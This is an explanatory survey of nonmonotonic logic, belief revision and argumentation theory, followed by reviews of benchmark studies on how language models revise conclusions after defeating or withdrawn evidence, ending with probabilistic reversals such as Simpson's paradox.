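In System P, learning a fact that seems irrelevant can still block a conclusion. "Birds normally fly" does not imply in P that red birds normally fly, because P allows orderings in which red birds are odd. Lehmann and Magidor, in *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?*, argue that any reasonable system should also obey rational monotony, which says that if A |∼ C, and A does not normally imply not-B, then A and B |∼ C. So a reasoner who learns that a bird is red should still conclude that it flies, unless birds are normally not red. They prove that a reasoner obeys both P and this rule exactly when the ordering can rank all situations by how normal they are, with ties allowed.

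In *Robert Stalnaker's Counter-Example to Rational Monotony*, Strasser and Antonelli (2024) describe a case about three composers. Someone believes that Verdi is Italian and that Bizet and Satie are French. They then learn that Verdi and Bizet are compatriots. They no longer know the nationality of either, but they still believe that Satie is French, and they can no longer rule out that Verdi and Satie are compatriots. If they then learn that Verdi and Satie are compatriots, all three share a nationality, which could be Italian or French. Stalnaker thinks they should now stop believing that Satie is French, although rational monotony requires them to keep believing it.

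The rule has more support from probability than the story suggests. Suppose that each of the three original beliefs has a 95% chance of being right, that the errors are independent, and that each composer is either French or Italian. The probability that Satie is French is 0.95 after the news about Verdi and Bizet, and it stays at 0.95 after the news about Verdi and Satie, because only one original belief must be wrong for all three to be French, while two must be wrong for all three to be Italian. Withdrawing the conclusion makes more sense if the beliefs about Bizet and Satie came from the same book, since one error could then explain both, or if the person has no way to compare how likely the possibilities are. A model may therefore be right to drop a conclusion after apparently neutral evidence, but only if it has a reason of this kind.

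### Two competent answers to one question

The best-known conflict between defaults is the Nixon diamond. Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans normally are not, and Richard Nixon was both. Neither default is more specific than the other, so there are two extensions. A sceptical reasoner accepts only what holds in every extension, and answers "unknown" when asked whether Nixon was a pacifist. A credulous reasoner accepts what holds in at least one, and can answer "yes" but should recognise that "no" has equal support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that credulous reasoning is useful for mapping out the options before choosing among them, and sceptical reasoning for identifying uncontested conclusions.

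Suppose Quakers are pacifists by default and Republicans are not. Asked whether Nixon was a pacifist, a sceptical reasoner answers "yes" on learning that he was a Quaker, then "unknown" on learning that he was also a Republican. A credulous reasoner can answer "yes" both times. Neither is making an error, so a test that accepts only "unknown", or only "yes", as the final answer will mark a competent reasoner wrong unless the question states which standard to use. Benchmarks built on these logics also have to choose between the two standards. The defaults also don't determine how confident a reasoner should be that Nixon was a pacifist, which would depend on what proportion of Quaker Republicans are pacifists.

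Competent reasoners can disagree about whether to accept a conclusion even when nobody directly disputes it. If pacifists and non-pacifists in this example are both normally politically active, then Nixon is politically active in both extensions, but for conflicting reasons. John Horty thinks one may accept such conclusions when they are valuable and mistakes would do little harm, but should avoid them when mistakes would do more. Similarly, a cautious reasoner who knows that penguins are exceptional birds may refuse to infer that a penguin has wings. Lehmann and Magidor accept that their method for drawing conclusions from defaults doesn't pass on the normal features of a class to its exceptional members, so it wouldn't support the inference about wings.

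Billington gives a case in which the answer depends on the standard of proof. Applied to the parcel, the case would start with a log suggesting that the parcel arrived. If the driver was ill, it probably did not. One colleague says the driver was ill, and another, equally reliable, says the driver was well. On the balance of probabilities, the standard for civil trials, the parcel arrived, because the argument against that conclusion rests on a disputed claim. Under the criminal standard, beyond reasonable doubt, the possibility of illness is enough to block the conclusion. A fair answer key would have to include the standard that applies.

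### Arguments that attack one another

Phan Minh Dung's 1995 theory leaves out the content of arguments and represents a dispute as a graph in which each point is an argument and each arrow is an attack, whether by rebutting or undercutting. A set of arguments is admissible if no member attacks another and if, whenever an outside argument attacks a member, some member attacks it back. A preferred set is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains.

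Let A be the argument from the log to the parcel's arrival, B the notice that software filled in the log, and C the later message that the notice concerned another depot. B attacks A, and C attacks B. The three arguments form eight possible sets, which are few enough to check by hand:

- The empty set is admissible, since it has no members to defend.
- {C} is admissible, because nothing attacks C.
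- {A} fails, because B attacks A and A does not attack B.
- {B} fails, because C attacks B and B does not attack C.
- {A, B}, {B, C} and {A, B, C} fail, because each contains an attack between its own members.
- {A, C} is admissible. Its members don't attack each other, and C attacks B, the only attacker of A.

With A alone, the only preferred set is {A}. Adding B changes it to {B}, and adding C changes it to {A, C}, so the conclusion about the parcel stands. A, the argument from the log, is therefore accepted, rejected and accepted again as the messages arrive, a pattern called reinstatement. The graph doesn't record the order of the messages, so a reasoner who follows the theory reaches the same final answer if C arrives before B.

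The Nixon diamond is a graph in which two arguments attack each other. Each forms a preferred set on its own, which gives the same choice between sceptical and credulous answers. But the basic theory doesn't allow for partial defeat, so the employee's vague memory either attacks the argument from the log or doesn't.

### Taking evidence back

A reader may also have to give up a belief because evidence is withdrawn, for example if the courier firm retracts its report of a log entry. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson analysed such changes in 1985 in a theory of belief revision called AGM, after their initials. They represent a person's beliefs as a set that includes all its logical consequences. Revision adds a belief and removes whatever conflicts with it. Contraction removes a belief p and adds nothing. The set then no longer implies p, unless p is a logical truth. If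 p was not in the set, contraction changes nothing.

Contraction usually requires a choice. Suppose someone believes that the log has an entry and that, if it does, the parcel arrived. To stop believing that the parcel arrived, they must give up at least one of these beliefs, and logic alone doesn't determine which. In AGM, the choice depends on how entrenched each belief is.

The theory is less helpful when the person gives up the log entry itself. The AGM rules let them keep believing in the delivery, even though that belief came from the entry, because the set doesn't record which beliefs came from which. The same gap causes trouble for the recovery rule, under which removing a belief and then adding it back restores every belief lost in the removal. Sven Ove Hansson imagined someone who reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, learns that the book is a novel, and stops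 believing that she had any children. A reliable source then says that she had a child. Recovery would restore the belief that she had both a son and a daughter, even though the only evidence for it was the novel.

Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system, a program he described in 1979, keeps the missing record by storing each conclusion with its justifications. Each justification lists the statements that must be "in" (currently accepted) and those that must be "out" (not currently accepted). A conclusion is in if at least one of its justifications is satisfied without relying on the conclusion itself. In the parcel example, the conclusion that the parcel was delivered could have one justification from the courier's log, which requires "software filled in the log" to be out, and another from the porter's independent log.

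| Latest event | Courier's log supports delivery | Porter's log supports delivery | "The parcel arrived" | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both report an entry | Yes | Yes | In | 0.99 |
| The firm withdraws its report | No | Yes | In | 0.90 |
| The porter withdraws too | No | No | Out | 0.50 |
| The firm confirms its entry after all | Yes | No | In | 0.90 |
| The firm announces that software filled in the log | No | No | Out | 0.50 |

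When the firm withdraws its report, the conclusion stays in because the porter's log still supports it. The answer should therefore stay the same, but the credence should fall from 0.99 to 0.90. Labelling a conclusion "out" doesn't mean it is false. "The parcel did not arrive" is a separate statement, and it is out in every row because nothing supports it.

The record also prevents a mistake with copied evidence. The firm's tracking page gets its data from the courier's log, so its justification depends on the log entry. If the firm withdraws the entry, the page no longer supports the conclusion either, even though its text is still in the context. A reasoner who only counted the remaining documents would wrongly keep the conclusion.

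Gilbert Harman objected to such requirements on the ground that people rarely remember why they came to believe something, and can't be expected to drop every belief whose original support has gone. The objection is weaker when a model has all the relevant documents in its context and can consult them again, but stronger for what the model learned in training.

### Objections to the logics

Some critics think a special logic is unnecessary because ordinary deduction is enough and only the premises change, as when someone assumes that Tweety is a normal bird and later drops the assumption. This account fits the Tweety example well, but when several assumptions could be dropped, the person still has to choose among them, and rules such as cautious monotony limit the choice.

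Stalnaker raised the more basic problem that it is unclear what notion the designers of these systems want to capture. The variety of systems makes this problem more pressing. Straßer (2025), in *Nonmonotonic Logic*, acknowledges that the field appears to lack unity and responds by showing how to translate between systems based on arguments, on consistent sets of statements, and on orderings of situations. Translation can show that two systems agree, but it doesn't settle whether to reason sceptically or credulously. Billington accepts the variety and builds eight reasoning procedures into one logic, arguing that the same information can support different sensible conclusions.

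There are also doubts about right weakening, a rule that almost everyone accepts. It says that whoever draws a conclusion should also accept everything it logically implies. Crupi, Dalmonte and Iacona (2025), in *Non-Monotonicity and Contraposition*, find this very plausible for conclusive reasoning but more problematic for reasoning in general, because evidence can support a claim without supporting a weaker one. For example, the log entry supports "the parcel arrived on Monday" but not "the parcel arrived on Monday or it didn't", which was already certain. The objection succeeds if A |∼ B means that A is a reason for B, but not if it means only that B is believable given A. The second meaning is the relevant one when an experimenter asks a model for its answer.

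The rules have some support as a description of how people reason. *Coherence and Nonmonotonicity in Human Reasoning* (2005), by Niki Pfeifer and Gernot Kleiter, reports four experiments on three rules of system P, including Or. People's inferences agreed relatively well with the bounds that coherent probabilities allow. This agreement doesn't prove that the rules are correct, but it answers the objection that only logicians would follow them.

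Real reasoners may be unable to follow the rules perfectly. Applying a default requires checking that nothing known contradicts it, and in default logic with quantifiers such as "all" and "some", no program can do this in every case. Lehmann and Magidor showed that the problem is easier in simpler languages without quantifiers, where deciding what follows in system P is about as hard as deciding whether a formula of ordinary logic is always true. Even so, a reasoner may draw a conclusion and only later notice that it conflicts with information the reasoner already had. A model that drops an answer after reading a new sentence may have found such a conflict when it rechecked, in which case the new sentence prompted the change but wasn't evidence against the answer.

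## How language models respond to defeaters and withdrawn support

People give up some conclusions that deductive logic would let them keep. In an experiment published in 1989, the psychologist Ruth Byrne told participants that if a woman has an essay to finish, she will study late in the library, and that she has an essay to finish. Asked what followed, 96% concluded that she will study late in the library. Other participants were also told that if the library stays open, she will study late there, and only 38% of them drew the same conclusion.

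The third premise doesn't say that the library will close, and the conclusion still follows deductively from the other two. But it reminds people of a way the rule about essays can fail, so it acts as a partial undercutter. A third premise about another reason to study, such as having textbooks to read, doesn't raise this doubt, and most people who heard one kept the conclusion. Psychologists call this experiment the suppression task. How far confidence should fall depends on how often the library closes early, so the experiment's percentages are not a standard for correct reasoning.

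In *Belief Revision*, Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024) turned the task into a test called Belief-R and gave it to about 30 language models. A model from the GPT-4 series wrote the premises, and human annotators voted on whether each third premise added a requirement, like the open library, or another reason, like the textbooks. The model being tested should weaken its conclusion to "she may or may not study late in the library" if the premise adds a requirement, and keep its conclusion if the premise adds another reason. The models generally struggled to weaken their conclusions when they should, and those that did so more reliably tended to drop conclusions they should have kept.

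The scoring is open to dispute because the question asks what "necessarily" follows. The conclusion still follows in textbook logic after the library is mentioned, but a model that keeps it is marked wrong.

### Adding evidence against a conclusion

Belief-R consists of fixed questions whose right answers depend on what people find plausible. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) instead uses conversations generated by a program. The program builds a network of facts and rules, describes part of it in English, and reveals the rest one sentence at a time. After every sentence, it computes the correct answer from the network and asks the model the same question again. The objects have invented names, such as Kitylu, so a model can't answer from memory.

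Some conversations test inheritance, in which an object has the properties of its category unless something blocks them, as with Tweety the penguin. Others test default reasoning, in which the answer depends on a chain of rules such as "red objects are generally cubic". The default conversations also contain distracting facts and disagreements between experts of different reliability. A more reliable expert can reinstate a conclusion that a less reliable one has defeated. The model must also say in these conversations whether each update strengthened the case for the conclusion, weakened it or had no effect.

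Sadhu and colleagues examined cases where a model had just answered "yes" and then received an update that either supported or defeated the conclusion. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after each kind of update for some of the models.

| Model | Default: supporting | Default: defeating | Inheritance: supporting | Inheritance: defeating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0 | 3.5 | 95.8 | 71.2 |
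| GPT-5-mini | 87.1 | 20.3 | 100.0 | 99.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 69.7 | 14.9 | 89.9 | 53.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99.4 | 90.7 | 93.5 | 68.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6 | 30.7 | 91.8 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-32B with extended thinking | 88.1 | 87.3 | 97.3 | 90.8 |

Sadhu and colleagues call the difference between the two accuracies the bias gap. It was statistically significant in 17 of the 19 model-task pairs that they could test. They interpret it as confirmation bias, the human habit of accepting evidence that agrees with one's beliefs and resisting evidence that doesn't. But a statistically significant gap can be small. Qwen3-32B with extended thinking had a significant gap of only 0.8 percentage points on default reasoning.

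GPT-5.1 had the largest gap in accuracy between supporting and defeating updates. On default reasoning, it was right after 97.0% of supporting updates and 3.5% of defeating ones, about as well as a program that always answered "yes" would have done. Sadhu and colleagues did not explicitly enable its reasoning, and they told every model to output only the answer word.

Extended thinking, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, almost closed the gap between Qwen3-32B's accuracy after supporting updates and after defeating updates on default reasoning. Accuracy after defeating updates rose from 30.7% to 87.3%, while accuracy after supporting updates fell from 97.6% to 88.1%. This is good evidence that thinking helps, because the same model produced both sets of answers. But thinking can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-5-mini also reasons before it answers and was right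 after only 20.3% of defeating updates.

Despite this failure, GPT-5-mini's other answers correctly identified the update as weakening the case 95.4% of the time. Llama-3.1-70B's did so 85.1% of the time, yet its main answer was right after only 14.9% of these updates. Sadhu and colleagues describe such models as knowing the effect of the evidence without acting on it.

The order of the two questions also affected the results. Normally the model answered the main question and then named the effect of the update. When six models were given the questions in reverse order, Gemma-4-31B's accuracy at recognising a weakening update fell from 97.0% to 26.4%, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 80.3% to 41.4%. These models had apparently been working out the effect partly from the answer they had just given. The bias gap did not shrink much for any of the six, and for Qwen3-32B it grew from 67.0 to 81.6 points.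 Gemma-4-26B-A4B, which had shown no gap on default reasoning, now showed a gap of 25.9 points.

The six models did not include GPT-5-mini or Llama-3.1-70B, so it is unclear how well these two would recognise a weakening update if they had to name its effect first.

### Whether the answer should be "no" or "unknown"

Some of the extreme scores may come from the answer key. For example, if a Kitylu is red, red objects are generally cubic, and cubic objects generally float, a model should conclude that the Kitylu floats. The model then learns that the Kitylu is an exception to the rule about red objects. This undercuts the case for floating without suggesting that the Kitylu sinks, so the answer becomes "unknown".

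Sadhu and colleagues describe the correct revision as a change from "yes" to "no", but some of their updates only call an object an exception to a rule. Marking "no" as the correct answer in such cases would penalise a careful reasoner. The inheritance instructions remove this problem by defining "no" as the answer when something explicitly blocks the inheritance. The default reasoning instructions don't define "no", and the model has to judge whether the information supports the hypothesis, so "no" could mean either that the support has gone or that the hypothesis is false.

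GPT-5-mini's scores fit this explanation well. It was right after 99.7% of defeating updates when the instructions defined "no", and after 20.3% when they didn't. It also ended on its original, now wrong, answer in only 2.0% of the stretches of default conversation in which the correct answer changed. If it often moved from "yes" to "unknown", that change was consistent with calling the update weakening, so the model did act on its own classification.

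The number of updates supports the same conclusion. An update counts only if the model's previous answer was "yes", so a model that keeps answering "yes" when it should revise should have more of them. GPT-5.1 had 1,282 defeating updates on default reasoning. GPT-5-mini had 1,049, close to the 1,094 for Gemma-4-31B, which usually revised correctly.

The answer key can't explain every model's failures. GPT-5.1 ended on its original answer in 43.3% of the stretches where it should have changed, and Qwen3-32B without thinking did so in 48.3%. On inheritance, where the instructions are clear, eight of the ten setups still had gaps between 18 and 48 points. Models therefore resist defeating evidence, but probably less than the default-reasoning scores suggest.

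Another explanation for the difference between the tasks, from Sadhu and colleagues, is that default conversations contain more varied updates and so more opportunities to go wrong. Both explanations could be true. Counting how many wrong answers were "unknown" would show how much each contributes, as would rerunning the default conversations with a definition of "no".

There is a similar doubt about how the effect of an update is scored. Under the answer key, further negative facts have no effect once a conclusion stands at "no", but Llama-3.1-70B labelled such facts as weakening 83.9% of the time. This is a mistake if only a change of answer counts as an effect. But further evidence can also lower someone's credence in a claim they already doubt. For example, someone who doubts that a parcel was delivered because a neighbour saw no courier can doubt it more on learning that a camera recorded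 no delivery.

### Taking support away

Support withdrawal removes something from the evidence instead of adding a defeater to it. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tested withdrawal on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral and OLMo families. The models had between 4 and 32 billion parameters.

In the simplest task, the model should choose whichever of three candidates has priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. In one example, A scores 7, B scores 9, C scores 5, and B has priority, so the correct answer is B. The experimenter then withdraws the statement that B has priority and asks again. The correct answer is still B, because B has the highest score. In other cases, the candidate who loses priority doesn't have the highest score, so the answer should change.

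Before the withdrawal, the models' accuracy was 100%. Afterwards it averaged 46.7% when the answer should have stayed the same and 93.1% when it should have changed. A single mistake could produce both numbers, so they don't necessarily show that the models are good at revising answers and bad at keeping them. The table compares the models with three simple strategies.

| Strategy or model | Answer should stay (% correct) | Answer should change (% correct) |
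|---|---|---|
| Always repeat the original answer | 100 | 0 |
| Rule out the candidate who lost priority | 0 | 100 |
| Compare all three scores again | 100 | 100 |
| Average of ten models, answer only | 46.7 | 93.1 |
| Average of ten models, brief reasoning first | 74.5 | 91.8 |
| Qwen3-14B, answer only | 17.1 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, answer only | 91.1 | 96.8 |

Qwen3-14B's results are close to those of a program that disqualifies any candidate that loses priority. Such a program always gets the changing cases right, because in those cases the better of the other two candidates is also the best overall. Some of the models' written explanations contain this error, comparing only the scores of the other two candidates after one lost priority.

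The models treated the loss of one reason for choosing B as a reason against choosing B. This mistake is more serious than confusing "we withdraw the claim that B has priority" with "B does not have priority", since the scores decide the answer here under either statement. A truth maintenance system would have the surviving justifications on record, but a language model has to find them by going back over the text.

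When models wrote a brief explanation before answering, their accuracy rose from 46.7% to 74.5% in cases where the answer should have stayed the same, and barely moved in cases where it should have changed. The explanation therefore helped models distinguish the two cases, rather than merely making them less likely to revise their answers. They still dropped about a quarter of the answers they should have kept.

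Park and colleagues also adapted three existing collections of reasoning problems. On FOLIO, a set of logic problems in English, the models were right 30.9% of the time when the answer should have stayed the same and 81.3% when it should have changed. On ProofWriter, which asks what follows from lists of facts and rules, the figures were 28.6% and 42.3%. The low scores are not entirely due to the withdrawal, because the models had answered only 63.1% of the FOLIO questions and 52.7% of the ProofWriter questions correctly beforehand. On bAbI, which involves keeping track of changing situations, the models did better when the answer should have stayed the same (64.5%) than when it should have changed (56.4%), so they don't drop too many answers on every kind of problem.

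Instructing models to be more careful did little. Park and colleagues tried several kinds of instruction on five of the models, and a reminder to review the remaining evidence was the most helpful for keeping answers. When the answer should have stayed the same, this reminder raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 points across the four collections, compared with 1.4 points for a general request to be accurate. On FOLIO, the reminder slightly lowered accuracy.

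Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a task, worked far better. Afterward, all five models got at least 98.8% of the priority questions right when the answer should have stayed. Fine-tuning on each of the other collections raised accuracy on that collection by 31.5 to 53.2 points on average. But training on the priority task raised accuracy by only 6.0 points on FOLIO, 2.0 on ProofWriter and 5.8 on bAbI, and Llama-3.1-8B became worse on FOLIO. The models may mostly have learned what the right answers look like in each task, since a general habit of checking what evidence remains would probably have improved accuracy more on the other collections.

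It is also hard to tell whether a model that keeps its answer has rechecked the evidence or just repeated itself. Park and colleagues tested this by blocking the last token of the prompt from drawing directly on parts of the earlier text. On the priority task, when the model should have kept its answer, blocking the original evidence lowered accuracy by 12.3 points, while blocking the model's own earlier answer changed accuracy by less than one point. This suggests that the model used the evidence to some extent. However, information can reach the last token by other routes, and the other collections showed no consistent difference between the two kinds of blocking.

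All these results are about the models' answers, not their confidence. This makes little difference in the priority task, where the rule fully determines the answer both times. It matters more for the parcel with two logs, where withdrawing one entry should lower a model's confidence without changing its answer from "yes". A test that records only the answer can't show whether the model's confidence fell.

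### Diagnosing what was defeated

A model may revise its answer correctly without understanding what went wrong with its evidence. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) tests this understanding directly. Its problems are small formal theories made of premises, rules and preferences, and a program computes which arguments survive. In one of its twelve tasks, the model sees a claim that the theory doesn't justify. It must find every point where the support fails, name the defeater, and say whether it undermines, rebuts or undercuts. Some problems also require the model to explain why an attack on the defeater fails.

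The best of the 18 models tested, Gemini 3.8 Flash with high reasoning effort, solved 82.4% of the problems across all twelve tasks but only 57.5% of the diagnosis problems. A diagnosis with any mistake counts as failed. The model's average diagnosis score with partial credit was 93.6 out of 100, which implies that its failed diagnoses averaged about 85. So it usually found most of what had gone wrong, even though it failed 42.5% of the diagnosis problems.

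In another task, models classify claims as justified, overruled or undecided. "Overruled" describes what has happened to the arguments for a claim and needn't mean that the claim is false, which avoids the ambiguity of "no". Deveci and colleagues found more errors on undecided claims and on claims with long derivations. A further task specifies which standard applies, including whether to reason credulously or sceptically, so a model doesn't have to guess.

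Training a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, by rewarding correct solutions raised its success on new problems from 20.4% to 53.3%, but the gain was uneven. On tasks that ask for a change to the theory, such as adding an argument that defeats a claim, success rose from 24.4% to 80.0%. On tasks that ask for an analysis of the theory or a formal version of it, including diagnosis, success rose from 16.4% to 26.6%. Learning to produce defeaters evidently doesn't bring an equal improvement in working out their effects.

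Even before this training, the small model scored above 92% on LogicNMR and BoardgameQA, which state their rules and exceptions explicitly. On Belief-R, it almost never revised a conclusion, before or after the training. Applying a stated exception seems much easier for it than noticing that "if the library stays open" implies one. It may also have taken "necessarily" in the question literally, in which case keeping the conclusion was correct.

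Almost all the problems in ArgGYM are written in symbols, so answers can be checked exactly. It is unclear how well the same models would diagnose defeat in ordinary documents, where a notice about delivery software, for example, isn't labeled with the inference it attacks.

### When step-by-step reasoning lowers accuracy

Reasoning before answering helped in the experiments on defeating updates and withdrawn support, but it often hurt in an earlier study, *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025). The study tested 28 models, none newer than 2024, on statements linguists call generics, such as "birds fly", which describe a kind of thing but allow exceptions. A typical question asked whether one can defeasibly infer that Tweety flies from "birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird".

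Without step-by-step reasoning, two of the best models, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 96.5% and 96.0% on 15 patterns of inference that experts consider uncontroversial. When Kirkpatrick and Sterken asked the models to reason step by step, accuracy fell by an average of 11.1 points among the 18 models that had scored above 75% without it.

Three models account for more than half of that fall. Yi Chat 34B and two versions of Llama 2 lost between 33 and 42 points each, and without them the average loss is 5.6 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost almost nothing, and one version of GPT-4o gained 17.4 points. The result shows that step-by-step reasoning can make models worse at this kind of inference, but not that it generally does.

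Kirkpatrick and Sterken read the wrong explanations given by three models. Some treated "birds fly" as "all birds fly", or rejected a reasonable inference because it wasn't deductively valid. Others relied too much on statistics, or took sensible steps and then drew a conclusion that conflicted with them. Step-by-step reasoning seems to have led some models to apply the standards of mathematical proof to a question about what one can reasonably expect.

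This helps explain the conflict with the other experiments. The priority task has a clear standard, and the difficulty is making sure to compare all three scores, so writing out the steps helps. The question about Tweety takes only one step, but a model has to apply the right standard, and writing more gives it more opportunities to switch to the wrong one. The age of the models may also matter, because developers have since trained many models specifically to reason before answering.

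Some of these models were also too quick to generalise from an exception. In one pattern, the premises are that heavy blocks are on the table, that blocks A and B are heavy, and that A is not on the table. A reasoner should still infer that B is on the table. On average, the 28 models accepted this inference only 59.2% of the time, compared with 80.5% for the Tweety pattern. Guessing would give 50%. If a model interprets the rule as "all heavy blocks are on the table", A disproves it, and the model may then discard the rule for B as well.

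*Evaluating Defeasible Reasoning in LLMs with DEFREASING* (Allaway and McKeown, 2025) uses generics on a much larger scale, with about 95,000 questions on whether a subtype inherits a property from its parent type. The questions cover five patterns of reasoning. Qwen3.5-4B scored 70.0% on them before training on ArgGYM and 70.2% afterwards.

When Deveci and colleagues compared twelve setups of various models, those with higher ArgGYM scores tended to score slightly lower on Allaway and McKeown's questions, with a rank correlation of -0.38. With only twelve setups, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance. Across the same setups, ArgGYM scores had a correlation of 0.82 with scores on δ-NLI, which tests whether models can tell if new information strengthens or weakens an everyday inference. A high score on one test of defeasible reasoning therefore doesn't reliably predict performance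 on another.

### How models can be both too slow and too quick

A model can fail to revise an answer because it rarely changes its answers in general, or because it can't distinguish cases where the answer should change from cases where it should stay the same. Measuring accuracy separately on the two kinds of case and averaging the results helps to separate these explanations. A model that always keeps its answer and one that always changes it both average about 50%, at least when changing the answer leads to the right alternative. An average well above 50% requires some ability to distinguish the cases.

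By this measure, GPT-5.1 showed almost no such ability on default reasoning. It averaged 50.3%, although the answer key may have lowered the figure. Qwen3-32B averaged 64.2% without extended thinking and 87.7% with it. In the priority task, the ten models averaged 69.9% when they answered immediately and 83.2% when they reasoned briefly first. Reasoning raised the average in both experiments, so it did more than replace one tendency with the opposite one.

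The trade-off that Wilie and colleagues found in Belief-R looks like a difference in how readily models withdraw a conclusion. If that is the main difference between them, models that withdraw more often will do better when they should withdraw and worse when they shouldn't. A benchmark with only one kind of case would rank such models by how readily they withdraw conclusions, though the ranking would appear to measure skill.

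Qwen3-32B kept too many answers after defeating updates on default reasoning, while the smaller Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B dropped too many in the priority task. Differences in willingness to revise answers can't explain why similar models make these opposite mistakes. One possible reason is that the models react to what the new sentence is about, without working out what all the evidence now supports. "Withdraw 'B has priority'" names the candidate that the model chose, so it seems to count against B. A sentence saying that a Kitylu is an exception to a rule about red objects doesn't mention floating, so the model has to trace a chain of rules to see that it matters.

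For the parcel, a model with this habit might keep answering "yes" after a notice that software filled in the log, because the notice doesn't mention the delivery. It might also answer "no" when the firm withdraws its report of a Monday delivery, even though the porter's log still shows one. An experimenter could test this explanation by changing the wording but not the evidence. If the explanation is right, models should revise their answers more often when the defeater mentions the conclusion, and less often when the withdrawal doesn't mention it.

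In experiments by Sadhu and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B handled both defeating and irrelevant updates poorly. On inheritance problems, it answered correctly after only 25.5% of defeating updates. In the easier branching hierarchies, where the irrelevant fact concerned a neighbouring category, it switched to a wrong answer after 36.2% of irrelevant updates, compared with 0.9% for GPT-5.1.

The probabilities that Llama-3.1-8B gave to the correct answer followed a similar pattern. In the easier conversations, they were on average only 0.68 times as far from their starting value after relevant updates as after irrelevant ones. For GPT-5.1 the ratio was 1.29. Models can also overreact to advice that opposes their answer, which is hard to reconcile with a general bias towards keeping it.

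For Gemma-4-31B, each additional step between the new fact and the question lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 6 percentage points, relative to its level at the start of the conversation. GPT-5.1 showed no such decline. Some models may therefore underreact to a defeater because it is several steps away from the conclusion, even if it affects the conclusion as strongly as a closer one would.

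### How these models compare with current ones

None of these papers tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, which were the strongest public models in December 2026. The most extreme failures come from GPT-5.1, Llama models released in 2024, and models small enough to run on one or a few graphics processors. ArgGYM includes more recent systems, but no Claude or proprietary OpenAI models.

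Gemini models have improved quickly. Their best scores on ArgGYM were 34.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 62.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 82.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Reasoning effort also makes a large difference, since Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 61.5% at its lowest reasoning setting. Current models with extended reasoning would probably find the priority task easy, and it would be a mistake to quote 46.7% or 3.5% as their baseline. They may still struggle when a defeater is implicit, when the evidence is long, or when a user asks for a quick answer and the model reasons little before replying.

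## How coherent probabilities can rise and then fall

In most of the experiments described so far, the model read in a later sentence that an earlier inference had failed or lost its support. Confidence can also fall without such a message, because two clues can each support a conclusion but together rule it out, as with Pollock's two witnesses to an assassination. A reader who sees the clues one at a time should become more confident in the conclusion after the first and give it up after the second, while still believing that each clue alone would support it.

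### Two clues that together refute what each supports

Suppose Ana goes to work on four days out of eight, twice by car and twice by bicycle. On one other day she drives to the hills with the bicycle on the roof, and she stays at home on the remaining three. A neighbour who doesn't know which of the eight days it is wonders whether Ana is at work.

| Number of days | Car | Bicycle | Ana at work |
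|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Gone | There | Yes |
| 2 | There | Gone | Yes |
| 1 | Gone | Gone | No |
| 3 | There | There | No |

With no evidence, the neighbour's credence is 4/8. The car is gone on three days and Ana is at work on two of them, so an empty drive raises the credence to 2/3. A missing bicycle alone would also raise it to 2/3. If both are missing, only the trip to the hills fits, and the credence drops to 0. The neighbour used the same table throughout and only struck out the days each clue excluded.

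The car is gone on half of working days and a quarter of other days, a likelihood ratio of 2, and the same is true of the bicycle. Treating the clues as independent would mean multiplying these ratios, which gives odds of 4 and a credence of 0.8 instead of 0. Multiplying is valid only if neither clue affects the chance of the other, both on working days and on other days. Under that condition, two supporting clues always support the conclusion more strongly together than either does alone. This kind of reversal can therefore happen only when the clues are connected, as they are here because Ana never takes both the car and the bicycle to work.

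Rudolf Carnap studied such cases systematically in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). Salmon, in *Confirmation and Relevance*, retells Carnap's example of a chess tournament with ten players who are equally likely to win. The probability that a man wins is 1/2. Learning that a local player won raises it to 3/5, and so does learning that a junior won. But two of the three local juniors are women, so learning both facts lowers it to 1/3.

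Carnap also showed that one clue can support each of two hypotheses while counting against the claim that at least one of them is true. In the tournament, the news that a woman won raises the probability of an out-of-town winner from 1/2 to 3/5, and that of a senior winner by the same amount, but lowers the probability that the winner is at least one of these from 7/10 to 3/5. Salmon imagines a medical researcher whose evidence makes viral pneumonia and bacterial pneumonia each more likely, but pneumonia overall less likely. This is possible only because a patient can have both kinds at once. A model can therefore coherently become less confident in a broad answer while becoming more confident in two narrower ones.

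### Simpson's paradox and explaining away

In Simpson's paradox, named after the statistician Edward Simpson, a pattern that holds in a whole population reverses in every part of it. Suppose a courier firm sells an express label, and these are the shares of parcels that arrive on Monday:

| Address | Express label | Ordinary label |
|---|---|---|
| City | 72 of 90 (80%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Country | 2 of 10 (20%) | 27 of 90 (30%) |
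| All | 74 of 100 (74%) | 36 of 100 (36%) |

An express label raises the credence in a Monday arrival from 0.55 to 0.74, but only because most express parcels go to city addresses, where more parcels arrive on Monday. At either kind of address, city or country, the label makes a Monday arrival less likely than it would be given the address alone. When the reader of an express label then learns the address, the credence rises from 0.74 to 0.80 if it is in the city and falls to 0.20 if it is in the country. It couldn't fall in both cases, because 0.74 is a weighted average of the two results.

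The right figure also depends on the question. The probability that an express parcel will arrive is 0.74. But someone deciding whether to buy the label should keep the mix of addresses fixed, which gives 0.50 with the label and 0.60 without it. Statisticians call this back-door adjustment. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven current models tables of counts and compared their answers to the second kind of question with back-door adjustments calculated from the models' own figures. The two agreed in almost every case.

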